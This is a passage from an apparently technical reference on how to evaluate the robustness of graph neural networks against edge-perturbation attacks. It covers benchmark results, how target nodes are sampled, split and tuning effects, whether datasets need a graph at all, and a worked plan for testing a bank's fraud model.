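The benchmark covers seven attacks and six graphs. The attacks are Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, FGA, GOttack and a simple baseline. FGA picks edges by their gradient, and GOttack looks for nodes with particular patterns of links around them. The graphs are four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and arXiv) and two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel). The targets were four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones, although some combinations were too slow to run.

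On each graph except arXiv, Ngo and colleagues made five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned every model separately on each split, trying 2,187 combinations of settings for a GCN. They then ran three rounds of grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model itself. In each round, they targeted 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, with budgets of one to five edges, and measured the errors before and after retraining.

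The total of 453,461 experiments counts every training run. About 78% were for tuning, and 98,960 were for the attacks themselves. The arXiv dataset had only one split, so its results are less certain.

No attack was the strongest everywhere. Nettack had the best average rank on homophilous graphs but the second worst on heterophilous ones, where FGA did best. Changing one edge made the ordinary GNNs misclassify more targets on heterophilous graphs (34%, against 28% on homophilous graphs), but changing five edges made them misclassify more on homophilous graphs (52% against 47%). If a test uses only one attack and one number of changed edges, its ranking of two models could therefore depend on that choice.

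### A simple attack as a check

The baseline attack, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate model. It randomly adds or removes a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the sampled node with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the sampled neighbour whose surroundings have the largest total feature values.

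This attack was the weakest of the seven on ordinary GNNs and homophilous graphs, but it often did better than the sophisticated ones against defended models. In one comparison of three defences on three graphs with five budgets, it was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it was the most damaging in 26 of 30 settings.

This is probably because the other attacks use edges chosen to fool a GCN or a similar surrogate, and those edges lose much of their effect on a model that works differently. If so, GRAND's good results against them partly reflect the attacks' poor transfer. When a nearly random attack does more damage than an optimised one, the test is still far from the worst case.

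The baseline is also fast. With a budget of one edge, it attacked 50 nodes on PubMed in less than two seconds, while Nettack took seven minutes and PGD took more than an hour.

### Which nodes to attack

Most earlier studies copied Nettack's method of choosing targets. They attacked the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest classification margins (the correct class's lead over the next best), the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues instead took ten nodes from each of five groups: highest margin, lowest margin, most links, fewest links and random.

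Attacks succeed less often on nodes with more links. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks fooled ordinary GNNs on 88% of nodes with one link, 61% with five and 31% with ten. Choosing some targets by their number of links lowered the measured success of attacks by 9.8 points on average, and by as much as 27 points on PubMed.

An invented example shows how the sample alone can change the result. Suppose an attack has these success rates:

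| Group | Success rate | Nettack's sample | Five-group sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 20% | 10 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Low margin | 90% | 10 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Random | 50% | 20 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Many links | 5% | – | 10 nodes |
| Few links | 50% | – | 10 nodes |
| Overall | | 52.5% | 43% |

The first sample has $2 + 9 + 10 = 21$ successes out of 40, and the second has $2 + 9 + 5 + 0.5 + 5 = 21.5$ out of 50. The attack's success rate falls from 52.5% to 43%, so the model looks almost ten points more robust, although neither the model nor the attack has changed.

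Ngo and colleagues conclude that ignoring degree overstates how fragile GNNs are. That is true for well-connected nodes, but neither sample estimates the rate for a typical node, which in this example is the random group's 50%. Most nodes in Cora have few links, so a sample in which a fifth of the targets are the best-connected nodes isn't representative either. It is better to report each group separately, because a bank may care most about a few hubs, while a social network may care about millions of new accounts with one or two links.

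### GNNGuard and attackers who don't know the defence

GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilous graphs. When the seven attacks changed one edge, they fooled it on an average of 5.0% of targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning. When they changed five edges, the average across evasion and poisoning rose to 17.6%.

These figures are compatible with the adaptive tests described earlier, in which GNNGuard gave little protection, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately studied attackers who don't know the defence. They gave PR-BCD direct access to only two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, so they didn't test GNNGuard this way. Their evidence supports the claim that GNNGuard stops most attacks computed on another model, but not the broader claim that it is robust.

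On Chameleon, GNNGuard's error rate was zero under every attack because it had removed every edge in the graph. The test counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model that ignores all edges gets a perfect score however inaccurate it is. On Squirrel, five of the attacks each produced an error rate of about 36%, whether they changed one edge or five, which suggests that the choice of edges hardly mattered there.

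GRAND's results are similarly ambiguous. One-edge evasion attacks fooled it on 19% of targets in homophilous graphs but only 3% in heterophilous ones. The lower figure means that fewer attacks succeeded, although the benchmark's appendix treats it as a sign that GRAND breaks down under heterophily. To tell whether the defence works or GRAND has stopped using the links, a reader also needs GRAND's accuracy on the unaltered graph and the accuracy of a network that ignores links.

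### Splits and tuning

One data split isn't enough to test a claim of reliability. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) showed this by training the same models on the standard split of three citation graphs and on another random split of the same size.

| Model | Cora: standard, other | Citeseer: standard, other | PubMed: standard, other |
|---|---|---|---|
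| GCN | 81.9%, 79.0% | 69.5%, 68.6% | 79.0%, 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8%, 77.9% | 71.0%, 67.7% | 77.0%, 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2%, 77.9% | 70.0%, 66.8% | 77.7%, 70.7% |

Changing the split changes which model ranks first on every graph. It also lowers the GCN's score on PubMed by 9.5 points, which is more than many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

Shchur and colleagues compared the models on eight datasets, using 100 splits, 20 random starting points for each split, and the same tuning procedure for every model. The GCN, the simplest of the GNNs, had the best average rank. On Amazon Photos, the GAT usually did about as well as the other models, but its accuracy was below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs, a fault that a single run would probably miss. At that rate, a developer who retrained the model every week would see such a failure about three or four times a year.

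Tuning changes attack results too. Ngo and colleagues found that attack success differed by 5.2 points on average between tuned models and models with fixed settings. In poisoning tests with five changed edges, tuning made GIN 21 points more vulnerable to SGA on Cora, but made GraphSAGE 19 points less vulnerable to Nettack on PubMed. Testing on untuned models can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice.

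Weak baselines are still common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in another paper that was already available. Some of these gaps probably come from differences in test procedure, which Ritzert acknowledges are hard to detect, and he did not correct for testing many differences at once. The leaderboard also leaves out attacks and distribution shift, so the finding applies to comparisons of ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

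Balancing splits can make them more comparable. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl et al., 2026) found that differences in the homophily of the test nodes explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy across random splits. The paper's method, HpStrat, groups nodes by local homophily and then by class, and divides each group evenly among the splits. On 13 of 15 datasets, accuracy varied less with HpStrat than with either random splits or splits balanced only by class.

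Balanced splits are useful for comparing two models on the same graph. They are the wrong choice for testing distribution shift, because they remove the differences between training and test nodes that such a test needs.

### Datasets where the graph adds nothing

We learn little about GNNs from even a careful comparison if the task doesn't require a graph. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks use links that nobody has shown to be useful. In traffic datasets, for example, researchers link sensors within a threshold distance, which they often choose by rule of thumb. Citations between papers are more natural links, but a paper's text might still predict its subject better than its citations do.

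They also criticise benchmarks for being too small. MUTAG, a collection of molecules, has only 188 graphs, so scores on it vary widely. They recommend that every benchmark report a well-tuned baseline that uses only the node features, and another that links nodes with similar features.

Baselines that ignore the graph can do surprisingly well. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, 2024) compared GNNs with a well-tuned MLP on seven of the most common datasets and found that the graph helped little on five. On Cornell, a graph of 183 university web pages, the best published MLP result beat every graph method in 57.3% of the papers that Ritzert examined. But taking the best result from many papers favours lucky results, especially on a dataset this small. If a fifth of Cornell's pages are in the test set, a single page changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage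 points.

If a dataset's links add nothing to accuracy, a model can ignore them and perform just as well. Resisting attacks on such a dataset is therefore not evidence of robustness on graphs whose links are needed. Useless links can also do harm. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues cite earlier work in which GNNs learned accidental patterns in the links and did worse on new data than models that used only the features.

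Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, propose a way to test the datasets themselves. Their framework, RINGS, makes versions of a dataset with no links, every possible link or random links, and others with node features that are blank, random or unique to each node. They tune a model separately on each version and check whether its scores differ significantly from those on the original. If a model does as well with no links, the links probably add nothing useful to the features, at least for that kind of model.

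RINGS also includes a measure that needs no labels or training. It calculates the distance between each pair of nodes once from the links, $D_S$, and once from the features, $D_F$. It scales both so that the largest distance is 1, and averages the differences over all pairs of the $n$ nodes:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big| D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j) \big|$$

Coupette and colleagues measure distance in the graph by how information spreads along the links, but counting steps is enough to illustrate the measure on the chain $u$–$v$–$w$ from the start of this reference, with features 1, 2 and 6. The scaled distances for the pairs $uv$, $vw$ and $uw$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from the links, and 0.2, 0.8 and 1 from the features. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so $\gamma = 0.2$. The lower the value, the more similar the patterns that the links and features describe. Even when the value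 is high, the links or the features could be irrelevant to the task, so the measure can't replace the comparison of scores.

In Shchur and colleagues' tests, however, the GCN beat both models that used only the features on all eight datasets. On Cora, it scored 81.5%, compared with 58.2% for the MLP. The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement. Shchur and colleagues trained their models on 20 labels per class, or 140 in total on Cora. In the 2026 study of poisoning certificates, which had about six times as many labels on a similar graph, the MLP was nearly as accurate as the GCN. Links seem to matter most when labels are scarce, so a developer should compare the models using the same number of labels as the real system will have.

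A second reply is that GNNs already work in practice. Frasca, Graziani and colleagues, in *Community Takes on the Future of Graph Learning*, cite traffic prediction in Google Maps, recommendations at Pinterest and the search for new antibiotics. Bechler-Speicher, one of the contributors, suggests that GNNs have a poor reputation because practitioners choose a popular model such as the GCN when their problem needs a more specialised one. She and several other contributors also worked on the 2025 criticism, so this reply is less a rebuttal than the same group's view of what GNNs do well. The examples show that graphs can be useful, but not that the systems would withstand an attack or a sudden shift.

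### Testing a fraud model before deployment

Suppose a bank wants to replace its fraud detector, a set of boosted trees that ignores links, with a GNN. Reviewers can check 1,000 accounts a week. On a random split, the trees catch 60% of fraudulent accounts within that capacity and the GNN catches 70%. (These figures and the limits below are invented.) The bank's reason for switching is this ten-point gain, so it decides before testing begins not to deploy the GNN if it does worse than the trees under realistic conditions.

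1. **Later periods.** The bank trains both models on data up to a cut-off date, with later accounts and payments hidden, and tests them on the next three months. It repeats this for several cut-off dates and tunes both models equally. Results on GraphLand and Elliptic suggest that the GNN's lead could shrink or disappear. The bank stops if the GNN doesn't beat the trees in most periods, or if it collapses in any of them. This test comes first because it is cheap and because, if the links add nothing, the bank can skip the rest.

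2. **Groups of accounts.** It checks new accounts with one or two links separately, along with fraudsters who deal mostly with honest customers. Measuring a catch rate of 70% to within five points takes about 320 confirmed fraud cases per group. If the GNN does worse than the trees in one group, the bank can let the trees handle that group. If it can't identify the group in advance, it stops.

3. **Ordinary faults.** It deletes payments and blanks out features at the rates recorded in its own logs, including those from its worst recent outage. It stops if a fault that happens several times a year removes the GNN's lead.

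4. **Attacks.** The targets are fraudulent accounts that the GNN catches, grouped by margin and number of links. The attacker can open accounts and send small payments to honest customers, at a realistic cost, but can't delete other people's payments. The bank starts with a simple attack that pays well-connected customers, then uses attacks computed on a surrogate, and finally an adaptive attack on the whole system. It repeats them with retraining if it plans to retrain the model on new data. The attacker's payments never change the correct label. The GNN loses its lead if an attack hides one in seven of the accounts it catches, because $70\% \times 6/7 = 60\%$. The bank stops if an attack that costs less than the fraud earns can do that.

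5. **Certificates.** These are needed only if the bank wants to guarantee that, say, no two added payments can hide an account. Present methods are weak against added links, so the lack of a certificate doesn't stop deployment. It does stop the bank from making that promise.

6. **Confidence.** The bank leaves this until the model is final, because any earlier repair would change the probabilities. It uses the most recent confirmed cases. If it plans to freeze accounts automatically at 95% confidence and only 80% of them turn out to be fraudulent, it cancels the automatic freezing but can still use the GNN to rank accounts for review. If it uses sets of labels, it has to check coverage for fraudulent accounts separately. When 2% of accounts are fraudulent, a model that always answers "honest" has 98% coverage and catches nobody.

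7. **A silent trial.** For three months, the GNN runs alongside the trees without affecting customers. Reviewers check accounts flagged by either model and a random sample of the others, since otherwise the bank would never learn about fraud that both models miss. The bank stops if the GNN catches less fraud than the trees for the same number of reviews.

The bank keeps the trees running after deployment and continues the random checks. If the GNN's catch rate falls below that of the trees, as could happen after an event like the dark market's closure, the bank switches back to the trees while it investigates.
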